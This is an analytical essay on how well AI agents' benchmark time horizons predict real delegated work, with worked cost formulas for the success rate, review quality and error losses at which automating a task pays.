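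The OpenAI figure is about what its published success rates imply. The curve through the two October rates reaches 80 percent at 16 minutes. But this estimate lies far outside the data, since the shorter of the two task-length bands starts at two hours, so small errors in the rates change it a lot. If the true rate for 4 to 8 hour tasks were 32 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38 percent it would be 6 or 7 minutes. Twelve minutes is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

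The comparison for Google uses internal data that the company published with Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model. According to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), agents are automating some components of AI research and development while people remain involved, but the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. That is consistent with a short horizon for unattended work, though it does not confirm a figure of 9 minutes.

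The 26.7-hour figure deserves more suspicion because METR did not measure it. Naam's comparison relies on a conversion from ECI scores to METR horizons and uses the best model available on that date. When Naam instead used the models that each company was using, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. With a real horizon of 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 means a predicted horizon of 6.6 hours. Faisal gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of a working week. If that is a 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is five to ten times shorter, then the 80 percent horizon is 4 to 8 hours, which is consistent with the 6.6 hours. The like-for-like gap between benchmark and delegated work is therefore probably closer to 30 times than 130 times.

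#### The replies

Naam lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right index to convert into a time horizon. The objection applies to the 26.7-hour figure, but much less to the matched comparison, which gives about the same result when it starts from a reported METR horizon instead of one converted from the ECI.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. Its models were not far ahead on benchmarks at the time. Mantell and Stewart give October ECI scores of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic could have better models in-house or use its agents better, but its published data don't show whether it does. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent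 in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures Claude's share of the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rate.

The most serious objection is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or for an improvement that no code change could produce. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. If a fifth of all delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80 percent success, and its measured 80 percent horizon would be close to zero.

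The table shows the size of this effect, calculated from OpenAI's two October rates. The calculation assumes that the same share of tasks was impossible in both bands and refits the curve to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that were impossible | 50 percent horizon on the rest | 80 percent horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| 10 percent | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
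| 20 percent | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |
| 50 percent | 8 h 10 min | 4 h 28 min |

If one task in five were impossible, correcting for that would nearly triple the 80 percent horizon, which is still far less than a factor of 30. Half the tasks would have to be impossible to bring the horizon near the 6.6 hours that the benchmarks predict, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI's researchers choose impossible tasks that often.

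Impossible tasks are therefore only part of the explanation. The rule on interventions could account for much of the rest, since agents may well have succeeded on more than 70 percent of 4 to 8 hour tasks when researchers helped. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so an agent seldom needs to ask what its user meant. The two scales of human time may also differ, because METR times people who are new to a project. A task that takes them three hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. If researchers based their estimates on their own speed, the agents' horizon would look shorter than on METR's scale.

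Naam also argued that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmarks would predict. Curves fitted to the March and October rates also show slow growth in the 80 percent horizon, from 13 to 16 minutes. But the 50 percent horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, which is close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. The 80 percent figures are less reliable than the 50 percent figures because they require a longer extrapolation, and the changing mix of tasks affects both.

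Naam's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's title. Benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks an agent can finish unattended in a real research organization. The ratio of benchmark horizon to actual task length depends too much on the rules for counting success to serve as a general correction factor.

### How workers rate AI output

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of success by task length, found hardly any relation between the two. The study took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10 percent. It collected up to two written examples of each task, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 models answered each example.

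People with experience of the job then confirmed that the example was realistic and reported how long it would take a person, which was between one and ten hours for most tasks. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. Answers rated 1 to 3 were not useful, and those rated 4 to 6 were useful after editing. A manager could use answers rated 7 or higher without edits. A 7 meant the work was minimally sufficient, an 8 meant it matched the quality of an average worker, and a 9 meant it was superior.

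Across all models and tasks, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. The next table shows success rates by task length, calculated from the coefficients of the fitted curves.

| Human time | At least minimally sufficient (7) | At least average (8) | Superior (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
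| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

At the lowest bar, the success rate in the workers' ratings falls by about 12 percentage points as task length increases from five minutes to eight hours. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's success rate falls from 94 percent to 27 percent over the same range. Expressed in the same terms as METR's curves, the slope in the workers' ratings is about 0.12, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.

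Mertens and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish two ways automation could arrive. With a steep curve, a better model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a given length, like a crashing wave. With a flat curve, it does somewhat better on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. The newer models they tested fit the rising-tide pattern, since frontier models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Large models also beat small ones, but mainly on short tasks.

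#### What a higher bar does to the horizon

Because the curve is so flat, the time horizon depends heavily on the quality bar. The 50 percent horizon is about 100 hours for minimally sufficient work, 2 hours 36 minutes for average work and a fifth of a second for superior work. The last figure means only that the models give superior answers less than half the time at any realistic task length. Even at the lowest bar, the 80 percent horizon would be about three seconds.

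These horizons are too sensitive to be useful, and the success rates are much more informative. For a one-hour task, raising the standard from 7 to 9 lowers the success rate from 63 to 29 percent. Cutting an eight-hour task to one hour raises the rate by only 6 percentage points. An employer with this kind of work would gain far more from accepting a lower standard, where that is safe, than from giving the agent shorter tasks.

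Splitting up a job could even lower the chance of success. If an eight-hour job consisted of eight one-hour tasks, each with an independent 63 percent chance of a good result, all eight would be good only 2.5 percent of the time. The models did the typical eight-hour task acceptably 57 percent of the time when it was given to them whole.

#### Why the curve is so flat

Rating errors may account for some of the flatness. GPT-5's curve gives success rates of 94 percent on five-minute tasks and 27 percent on eight-hour tasks. If raters wrongly rejected one good answer in five and wrongly accepted one bad answer in five, a model with those true rates would appear to succeed on 76 percent of the five-minute tasks and 36 percent of the eight-hour tasks. The drop would shrink from 67 points to 40, still more than three times the drop the study found. Random errors in the reported task times would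 flatten the curve further, as they do in METR's data.

Raters may also miss more mistakes in long tasks. They judged whether a manager would accept the work, but did not have to use it themselves. An error in an eight-hour analysis can stay hidden until someone acts on it, while an error in a five-minute email is usually easy to see. If raters do miss more mistakes in long tasks, the true success rate falls more steeply with task length than the measured one.

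Mixing different occupations does not explain the curve's shallow slope, which became slightly flatter when Mertens and colleagues controlled for occupation, the model and the rater's characteristics. They also fitted a separate curve to each job family. In about half of the families, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for every tenfold increase in task length. In the others, success had no statistically significant relation to length. The average success rate ranged from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text.

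The kind of task probably matters most. METR's long tasks are mostly chains of dependent steps, so a single mistake can ruin the result. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope of a success curve can be read as a measure of how many dependent steps a task has. A writing task may take a person eight hours because there is a lot to read and write, yet have few points where one error spoils everything after it. A model also receives the necessary facts in the prompt, whereas a worker might have spent most of the eight hours finding them.

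The study therefore supports a flat curve for tasks that supply the needed materials and produce text. It is weak evidence about agents that spend hours changing files, running programs and dealing with other people's systems. Its average success rates are also out of date. The 41 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the frontier models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60 to 70 percent in about 15 months within the study.

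### Correcting a benchmark horizon

An employer can correct a benchmark horizon by testing the agent on a sample of the work in question. Suppose an agent has a benchmark 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.8. Its curve predicts success on 86 percent of one-hour tasks and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 46 minutes. The employer gives the agent 100 different one-hour tasks, and the people who would use the results judge 70 of them minimally sufficient and 55 equal to an average worker's.

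If the slope is also 0.8 on the employer's tasks, the success rate at one task length is enough to calculate the new horizon. A 70 percent success rate on one-hour tasks gives a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 31 minutes. If the work must be of average quality, the success rate is 55 percent and the 80 percent horizon is 14 minutes. The benchmark overstated the horizon on the employer's tasks by a factor of about three and a half at the lower quality bar and nearly eight at the higher one.

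However, the slope may be closer to the 0.12 from the workers' ratings, in which case the same 70 successes would give an 80 percent horizon of less than a minute. Testing the agent on tasks of a second length shows which slope is closer. On 15-minute tasks, the agent should succeed 88 percent of the time if the slope is 0.8 and 73 percent of the time if it is 0.12. A hundred tasks are enough to distinguish these two rates. If the agent's success rate is hardly better on the shorter tasks, the employer should look for kinds of work that the agent does well instead of trying to shorten the tasks.

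Several details of the test affect the result as much as the agent does:

- The sample should be a random selection of tasks from one kind of work. At OpenAI, an average over monitoring and inference code would have described neither.
- The employer should record interventions and count success with and without them. A test without help underestimates an agent that will work alongside someone who can answer its questions.
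- Uncertain outcomes belong in the results as a separate number. Someone should examine a random sample of them by hand to find out whether most were failures.
- A person should attempt some of the tasks that the agent failed, to find out how many were impossible.
- The grader should be someone who will use the result, and should use it before deciding. Meeting two thirds of the criteria counts as a failure if the work has to go back.

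Anyone who quotes a horizon for real work should give the quality bar along with the success rate. "An 80 percent horizon of 31 minutes" is incomplete, because the same agent on the same tasks has an 80 percent horizon of 14 minutes at the higher quality bar. A complete statement would be that the agent produces minimally sufficient work, without edits or help, on 80 percent of 31-minute tasks of a specified type.

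## Calculating the success rate at which a paid task is worth automating

The required success rate is the lowest rate at which giving a task to an AI agent costs an employer no more than giving it to a person. It depends on wages, the price of an attempt, the cost of checking the work and the harm from an unnoticed mistake. For the two-hour example task below, it ranges from about 21 to 96 percent.

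| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | Wage cost of having a person do the task | $120 (two hours at $60 an hour) |
| a | Cost of one attempt by the agent | $5 |
| r | Cost of a person's review of one result | $20 |
| L | Error loss, the cost of a faulty result that someone accepts and uses | $2,000 or $20,000 |
| d | Share of faulty results that review catches | 80 percent |
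| p | The agent's success rate | Unknown |
| q | The person's success rate | 97 percent |

The error loss includes the cost of doing the work again as well as any damage, so it should never be smaller than W.

### If review catches every error

Suppose that a reviewer checks every result and never misses a fault, and that a person redoes each failed task. The employer always pays for the attempt and the review, and pays the wage only when the agent fails. Leaving human errors aside, the agent is worth using if

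$$a + r + (1-p)W \le W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge \frac{a+r}{W}$$

In the example, the required rate is 25/120, or about 21 percent. An agent that succeeds at that rate would break even, and one that succeeds half the time would cut the average cost from $120 to $85. Most of the required rate is due to the cost of review. If the agent's attempts were free, the rate would still be 17 percent.

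Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to GDPval, using the share of comparisons that a model won as its success rate. A professional's work cost $361 per task on average and a review cost $86, so a model had to win about 24 percent of the time to save money. GPT-4o won 12.5 percent and would have raised costs by about a tenth. GPT-5 won 39 percent and would have made the work 1.18 times cheaper and 1.12 times faster. By the same formula, using every GPT-5 result without reviewing or redoing any would have made the work 474 times cheaper.

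That calculation assumes that a professional starts again whenever the model's result is worse than the human one. But other experts who examined GPT-5's losing results most often called them acceptable but subpar, and rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. At most 18 percent of all its results were therefore unusable. If professionals redid only those, the work would be about 2.2 times faster, instead of 1.12. Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that the upper limit is 3.56 times, even if every result were usable, because review alone takes 109 of the 404 minutes a professional needs for the task.

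### If nobody reviews the result

Without review, every faulty result costs L, whether it came from the agent or from a person. The agent is worth using if

$$a + (1-p)L \le W + (1-q)L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1-p \le (1-q) + \frac{W-a}{L}$$

For automation to be worthwhile, the agent's failure rate can exceed a person's by at most the money saved on the task divided by the loss from an error. With a $115 saving and a $2,000 loss, that margin is 5.75 percentage points. The person fails 3 percent of the time, so the agent can fail at most 8.75 percent of the time and must succeed about 91 percent of the time. With a $20,000 loss, the margin falls to about 0.6 points and the required success rate rises to about 96 percent.

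The required rate never exceeds the person's own 97 percent as long as the agent is cheaper, however large the loss. Requiring 99 or 99.9 percent therefore needs another justification, such as people who do the job with fewer errors, or agent errors that cost more than human ones. If an agent's mistake cost $40,000 because it was harder to notice, and a person's mistake cost $20,000, the required rate would be 98.2 percent.

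An employer who knows p and q can solve the same inequality for L, the error loss. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time is worth using without review if a faulty result costs less than 115/0.07, or about $1,640. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and measures it in minutes of work. In one experiment, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes per task and got 84.5 percent of answers right, while consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and got 60 percent right. The second group saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The experimenters deliberately chose a task that the model did badly, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the formula than as a guide to what consultants can expect.

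The person who decides to use an agent may not bear the error loss. Suppose an employee gives the two-hour task to an agent with an 80 percent success rate and passes the result on unchecked. The employee saves two hours, but if the error loss is $2,000, the employer's expected cost rises from $180 to $405. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this conflict and finds that delegation can suit a worker but harm the institution, because the institution loses more from a failure.

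### If review misses some errors

Most reviews fall between these two cases. When the agent fails, the reviewer catches the fault with probability d and a person redoes the work for W. Otherwise, the faulty result goes into use and costs L. The agent is worth using if

$$a + r + (1-p)\bigl(dW + (1-d)L\bigr) \le W + (1-q)L$$

If an uncaught error costs $2,000 and review catches 80 percent of the agent's failures, each failure costs $496 on average. Having a person do the task costs $180, including $60 in expected losses from errors. The agent's attempt and the review cost $25, which leaves $155 to cover failures, so the agent can fail up to 155/496 of the time. It must therefore succeed about 69 percent of the time, or 83 percent if an uncaught error costs $20,000.

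This formula assumes that redone work has no errors, so it understates the cost of using the agent. A person who makes mistakes 3 percent of the time on the first try probably makes some on the redo too. Replacing dW with d(W + (1 − q)L) corrects for this. The table gives the required success rate with and without the correction.

| Share of faults that review catches | $2,000 loss, perfect redo | $2,000 loss, redo with 3% errors | $20,000 loss, perfect redo | $20,000 loss, redo with 3% errors |
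|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 86% | 93% | 93% |
| 80% | 69% | 72% | 83% | 85% |
| 90% | 50% | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| 95% | 28% | 43% | 38% | 59% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 3% |

The simplification has little effect when review is poor but a large one when review is good. In the bottom row, it absurdly implies that an agent that always fails is worth paying for, because its failures send the task to a person who then makes no mistakes.

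Review quality can matter as much as agent quality. Raising the share of faults caught in review from 80 to 95 percent lowers the required success rate by 26 to 29 points, even with the correction. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies deploy agents, found the same sensitivity when it varied how often human review was assumed to lead to a correct result. Lowering that rate from 90 to 80 percent raised the average share of cases sent for review by 23 points, to 76 percent. At the lower rate, no policy that let the agent handle any cases alone could guarantee reliability above 77.5 percent.

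#### When to stop reviewing

An agent that is good enough to use without review may still be cheaper with it. With a $2,000 error loss and a 95 percent success rate, the agent costs $105 per task without review and about $50 with it, compared with $180 for a person. Review costs r each time and turns a share d of the failures from a loss of L into a redo at W, so it pays as long as

$$1-p > \frac{r}{d(L-W)}$$

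In the example, the employer should keep reviewing until the agent succeeds 98.7 percent of the time, or 99.87 percent with the larger loss. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent has reached those rates, the employer would have to check about 225 results for the first rate and 2,400 for the second, and find no faults.

The formula also treats the length of the review as fixed, but a sensible employer would adjust it. Lijo assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding a fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If 20 minutes of review catches 80 percent of faults, κ is about 12.4 minutes. For a weak agent and a $2,000 error loss, the review length that minimizes total cost would then be about 56 minutes, enough to catch 99 percent of faults. This would lower the required success rate from 72 percent to about 40 percent, even allowing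 for errors in redone work. The calculation assumes that a reviewer can find any fault given enough time, but a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognize a fault will not find it.

Lijo's model also predicts that a better agent will make reviewed work faster but not more accurate. As faults become rarer, a reviewer who weighs the costs correctly spends less time checking, and the share of results that get through with faults stays the same. That share falls only once the agent is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

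### Paying for another attempt

After a failure, the employer can run the agent again instead of giving the task to a person. With perfect review, another attempt costs a + r and saves W if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile when that attempt's chance of success is above (a + r)/W, the same 21 percent threshold as for the first attempt.

If failures are independent, every attempt has the same chance of success, so retries do not lower the required rate. They increase the saving for agents above that rate and the loss for agents below it. At a 50 percent success rate, the average cost is $85 with one attempt, $67.50 with up to two and $50 with no limit. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that unlimited retries would make GPT-5's work 1.63 times cheaper than a professional's, compared with 1.18 times for one attempt. They estimated that GPT-4o's work would become almost twice as expensive as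 a professional's with unlimited retries.

If an agent tends to fail the same tasks every time, a second attempt may cost more than it saves, even if the first was worth making. The agent modelled on GPT-5 earlier succeeds on half of its first attempts but only 17 percent of its second ones. A second attempt therefore saves $20 in wages on average but costs $25, so the employer should stop after one. If a free automatic test could replace the reviewer, each attempt would cost only $5, and it would be worth allowing four.

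When the check is imperfect, each retry adds a risk of accepting a faulty result. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tested this on difficult questions, with an AI verifier that released an answer once its confidence reached a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, a second round raised the share of questions answered without a person from 32 to 63 percent, and the error rate among released answers from 13.5 to 14.4 percent. The number of wrong answers released per hundred questions therefore rose from about 4 to 9, and roughly 15 percent of the additional answers were wrong. If retries on the two-hour task had that error rate, the additional results would be worth having only if a mistake cost less than about $900.

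### The longest suitable task

A success curve converts each required rate into a task length. The conversion is simplest if all costs, including the error loss, grow in proportion to task length, because the required rate is then the same at every length. The next table uses the agent from the earlier example, whose 50 percent horizon was 10 hours on a benchmark but 2 hours 53 minutes on the employer's own tasks, with a slope of 0.8 on both.

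| Conditions for the two-hour task | Required rate | Longest task, 10-hour horizon | Longest task, 2 h 53 min horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 21% | 53 h | 15 h |
| Review catches 80%, $2,000 loss | 69% | 3 h 44 min | 1 h 5 min |
| Review catches 80%, $20,000 loss | 83% | 1 h 22 min | 24 min |
| No review, $2,000 loss | 91% | 32 min | 9 min |
| No review, $20,000 loss | 96% | 10 min | 3 min |

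The agent is suitable for the two-hour task in the first two rows when judged by its benchmark horizon, but only with perfect review when judged by its horizon on the employer's tasks. The figures in the first and last rows are the least certain because they are furthest from the success rates that tests measure well.

The error loss often stays the same when a task gets shorter, in which case the required success rate rises. For example, if a 32-minute task saves about $31 in wages and a mistake still costs $2,000, the agent needs a success rate of 95.5 percent instead of 91. The agent also succeeds more often on shorter tasks, but with the 10-hour horizon it doesn't meet the requirement until the task is down to about nine minutes. A short task with costly errors can therefore be a worse candidate for automation than a long one.

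### Why very long tasks become expensive

With perfect review and independent retries, the average cost of a success is (a + r)/p. As tasks get longer, a and r grow roughly in proportion to their length while p falls, so the cost of a success grows faster than the wage it replaces. How much faster depends on the curve used for extrapolation. The table shows the average number of attempts per success for an agent with a 10-hour horizon, with the cost as a share of the person's wage in brackets.

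| Human time | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 (42%) | 2 (42%) | 2 (42%) |
| 20 hours | 4 (83%) | 3.1 (64%) | 2.7 (57%) |
| 40 hours | 16 (333%) | 6.2 (130%) | 4.0 (84%) |
| 80 hours | 256 (5,333%) | 20 (407%) | 6.3 (131%) |

On all three curves, the agent is not worthwhile for an 80-hour task, but the cutoff is about 23 hours on the first, 32 on the second and 53 on the third.

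Cheaper computing would raise these limits only slightly. With a constant hazard rate, making the agent's attempts free would raise the limit from 23 to 26 hours, since review accounts for four fifths of the cost. Doubling the agent's horizon instead would raise it to 45 hours.

The calculation fails if the agent cannot do some tasks at all, because no number of attempts will produce a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which compares models by their expected cost per correct answer, avoids infinite costs by including a human expert among the options. An employer can do the same by limiting the number of attempts and giving the task to a person if they all fail. Dividing the job into parts may also help. Eight 10-hour parts, each reviewed and retried until correct, would cost $2,000 in total, compared with $4,800 for a person to do the whole job. This only works if someone can specify and check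 each part separately.

#### Whether the agents themselves are getting more expensive

The example's $5 per attempt may be too low for a leading model at the limit of its abilities. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart of how agents' horizons grow with the budget for each task. He divided the budget by the horizon to get the cost of doing work that would take a human an hour. The agents' lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

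The same agents were much more expensive on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At that higher price, an attempt costs as much as the engineer, so no success rate would make it worthwhile once review is added. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that the use of agents in real work would increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

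That conclusion rests on a few older models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 that Ord thought might be several times too high. His method also tends to overstate the cost of typical tasks, because the budget is a limit on every task and successes on very long tasks also affect the horizon. For example, raising the limit from $50 to $100 might let the agent finish a few eight-hour tasks and so lengthen a two-hour horizon only slightly. Dividing $100 by about two hours then gives roughly $50 an hour, even if the agent spends only $4 on a typical two-hour task. An employer can avoid this problem by recording what the agent spends on each attempt, including failed ones.

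### Paying for a more accurate system

So far, the agent's success rate has been fixed, but a company can pay to improve it, for example by training a model on its own data. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for 420 work tasks that involve interpreting images. It builds on a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues that identified the tasks and estimated the costs of data and computing. In experiments with an image-recognition model, more data, more training and larger models all reduced errors, but with diminishing returns, so each further gain in accuracy cost more than the last.

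Each successive improvement also saves less. In the example with imperfect review and a $2,000 loss, each failure costs $496, so halving the failure rate from 20 to 10 percent saves about $50 per task, the second halving about $25, and the third about $12. If the first halving costs $20,000 and each later one costs twice as much as the one before, a company with 1,000 such tasks should pay for one halving and stop at a 10 percent failure rate. A service that handles 100,000 tasks should pay for four, which would bring its failure rate to 1.25 percent.

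Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions about partial automation and scale. For a single company, automation was worthwhile for only about 11 percent of the pay for these image-related tasks, and most of the savings came from systems that did part of a task and left the rest to people. The share of pay worth automating rose sharply when one system could serve the whole economy.

Li and colleagues set the required accuracy by asking 3,778 people familiar with the jobs how often workers made mistakes. This in effect requires p to equal q, which is nearly right when errors are very costly but too strict when they are cheap. The example with a $2,000 loss and no review requires only 91 percent, not 97. Their method also leaves out review, which could lower the requirement much further.

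### Tasks that form a job

A single task is often useful only if the rest of the job is done well. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe. The economist Michael Kremer described such work in 1993 with the O-ring production function, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the expected value of a job is its full value V multiplied by the probability that each of its n tasks goes right:

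$$\text{expected value} = V \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

The cost of a mistake in one task then depends on how well people do the others. Let Q be the probability that all the other tasks go right. Giving one task to an agent without review lowers the expected value of the job by (q − p)QV and saves W − a, so the condition is the same as before with QV in place of L. Consider a job worth $20,000 that consists of ten two-hour tasks. If each of the other nine goes right 97 percent of the time, Q is 76 percent and the agent needs a success rate of 96.2 percent. If each goes right only 80 percent of the time, Q is 13 percent and the agent needs 92.7 percent, because the job would probably have failed anyway. Organizations that do careful work therefore need a higher success rate from an agent than careless ones do.

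The worker can also use the time the agent frees to do the remaining tasks better, as Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume in *O-Ring Automation*. Suppose the worker in the example uses the two free hours to raise the success rate on each of the other nine tasks from 97 to 97.5 percent. The job as a whole would then break even with an agent that succeeds 92.6 percent of the time, although the company saves no wages.

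Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the others, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that companies may have to automate several tasks at once or none. They also argue that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the exposure of each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

#### One check for several steps

Giving an agent several steps in a row can save on review. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a worker who checks only the final result and sends the whole sequence back if it is wrong. If a check takes t minutes and the agent succeeds at each step independently with probability qᵢ, the expected human time is

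$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n}$$

Suppose the two-hour task has four half-hour steps, each check takes 20 minutes, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of getting each step right and retries until its work passes. Checking every step takes 89 minutes on average, while checking only the final result takes 30. At 65 percent per step, delegating a single step isn't worthwhile, because it takes 31 minutes of checking to save 30 minutes of work. But delegating the whole task and checking only the final result would take 112 minutes, which is still less than two hours.

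The advantage depends on the final check being equally quick and reliable however many steps came before it, but a wrong figure from the first step may be very hard to spot in a finished report. Demirer and colleagues did find that the steps people already give to AI tend to be adjacent, and that AI does a smaller share of the work in occupations where the suitable steps are scattered. Their evidence is indirect because a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation.

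#### Why short tasks remain unautomated

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI examined why people still wrote their own emails when the best agents had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour. It attributed this partly to horizons varying by field and shrinking at higher success rates. It also argued that real tasks come bundled with others and depend on context. To answer an email about a possible job, an agent has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a meeting, it has to know what people said there.

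The formula should count the time needed to supply this context as part of each attempt. Suppose an email takes a person ten minutes to write. If explaining the situation to the agent takes four minutes and checking the draft takes three, the agent's success rate must be above 70 percent to save time. If explaining takes six minutes and checking takes four, even a perfect agent saves no time. For the same reason, an employer can't automate a long job simply by cutting it into pieces short enough for the agent. If a two-hour task is split into twelve ten-minute pieces and each takes five minutes to explain, the explanations take an hour, and checking takes more time.

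When the agent already has access to the relevant files and messages, the person has less to explain. This can lower the success rate at which automating the task is worthwhile, even if the agent is no better at the task itself.

### Work that tolerates many failures

The formulas so far compare an agent with a person who would otherwise do the task. In research and other kinds of search, the alternative is often that nobody tries the idea at all, and one success can pay for many failures. If a success is worth V and a perfect check identifies it, an attempt is worthwhile when

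$$p \ge \frac{a+r}{V}$$

If each attempt costs $25 to run and check, and a success is worth $100,000, the agent breaks even by succeeding once in 4,000 attempts. The search for a faster algorithm or a mathematical proof can work this way if a program can test each candidate. Many machine-learning experiments fail even when people run them, and a failed experiment in an isolated environment with a fixed budget costs little more than that budget. For such tasks, a time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, or even far below it, may be more relevant than one at 99 percent.

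This argument holds only if the check is very accurate, because false successes can easily outnumber rare real ones. If the agent succeeds once in 2,000 attempts and the check wrongly accepts 1 percent of failures, the employer gets about 20 false discoveries for every real one. If acting on each false discovery costs $2,000, the false discoveries add about $40,000 to the cost of each real one, though the search might still pay.

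A harder objection is that important research often takes several steps, each relying on the one before. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of getting each of five steps right and nobody can check the work until the end, a success takes an average of 100,000 attempts at the whole sequence. If someone can check each step before the next begins, it takes an average of 50 attempts at single steps. Low success rates are therefore tolerable in long projects mainly when intermediate results can be tested cheaply. A researcher who builds on an unchecked result is in much the same position as an employer who uses unreviewed work, and the error loss includes all the later work that depends on that result.

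## Setting the cost of review, the cost of errors and the human standard

For the two-hour example task, the required success rate ranged from about 21 to 96 percent, depending mostly on the assumptions about review and errors. Published studies give starting values for how long review takes, how many faults reviewers catch and how often people make mistakes. The cost of a mistake varies so much between jobs that an employer needs its own records to estimate it. Sometimes a regulator or a contract sets the required success rate.

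### How long review takes

GDPval has one of the few direct measurements of review time. Experts took 27 percent as long to review a model's result as professionals took to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues took the review times from monitoring software, but the professionals reported their own working times. The review times include only the first time each expert graded a task, and a manager who checks the same kind of report every week would probably be faster. But the graders could compare the result with a professional's version, which an employer's reviewer usually doesn't have.

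At 27 percent, reviewing the two-hour task would cost about $32 instead of the assumed $20. If review catches every fault, the higher cost raises the required success rate from 21 to 31 percent. If review catches 80 percent of faults and each missed fault costs $2,000, the required rate rises only from 69 to 71 percent, because the missed faults cost far more than the reviewer's time.

Checking can also take more time than the agent saves. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people who handed whole tasks to AI took 17.7 percent longer than people working without it, while those who used it for individual steps were 24.3 percent faster. The study attributes the slowdown partly to verifying, debugging and correcting the AI's work. The people who handed over whole tasks also tended to know less about them, so they might have been slow without AI too.

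An employer can measure review time by having staff log their hours by activity. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) counts the time an expert spends on setup, monitoring, review, correction and waiting for the AI. The log should separate these activities because the formulas treat them differently. Setup is part of the cost of an attempt, checking is the review cost, and correction is part of the cost of redoing failed work. Including correction in the review cost would therefore count it twice. The log should also cover the review that people's own work already gets, since only the extra review time is a cost of using the agent.

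### When output grows faster than review

How much review each result gets depends on how many results there are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and the monthly number per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers estimated that AI had raised each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

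The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that automated tools reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent.

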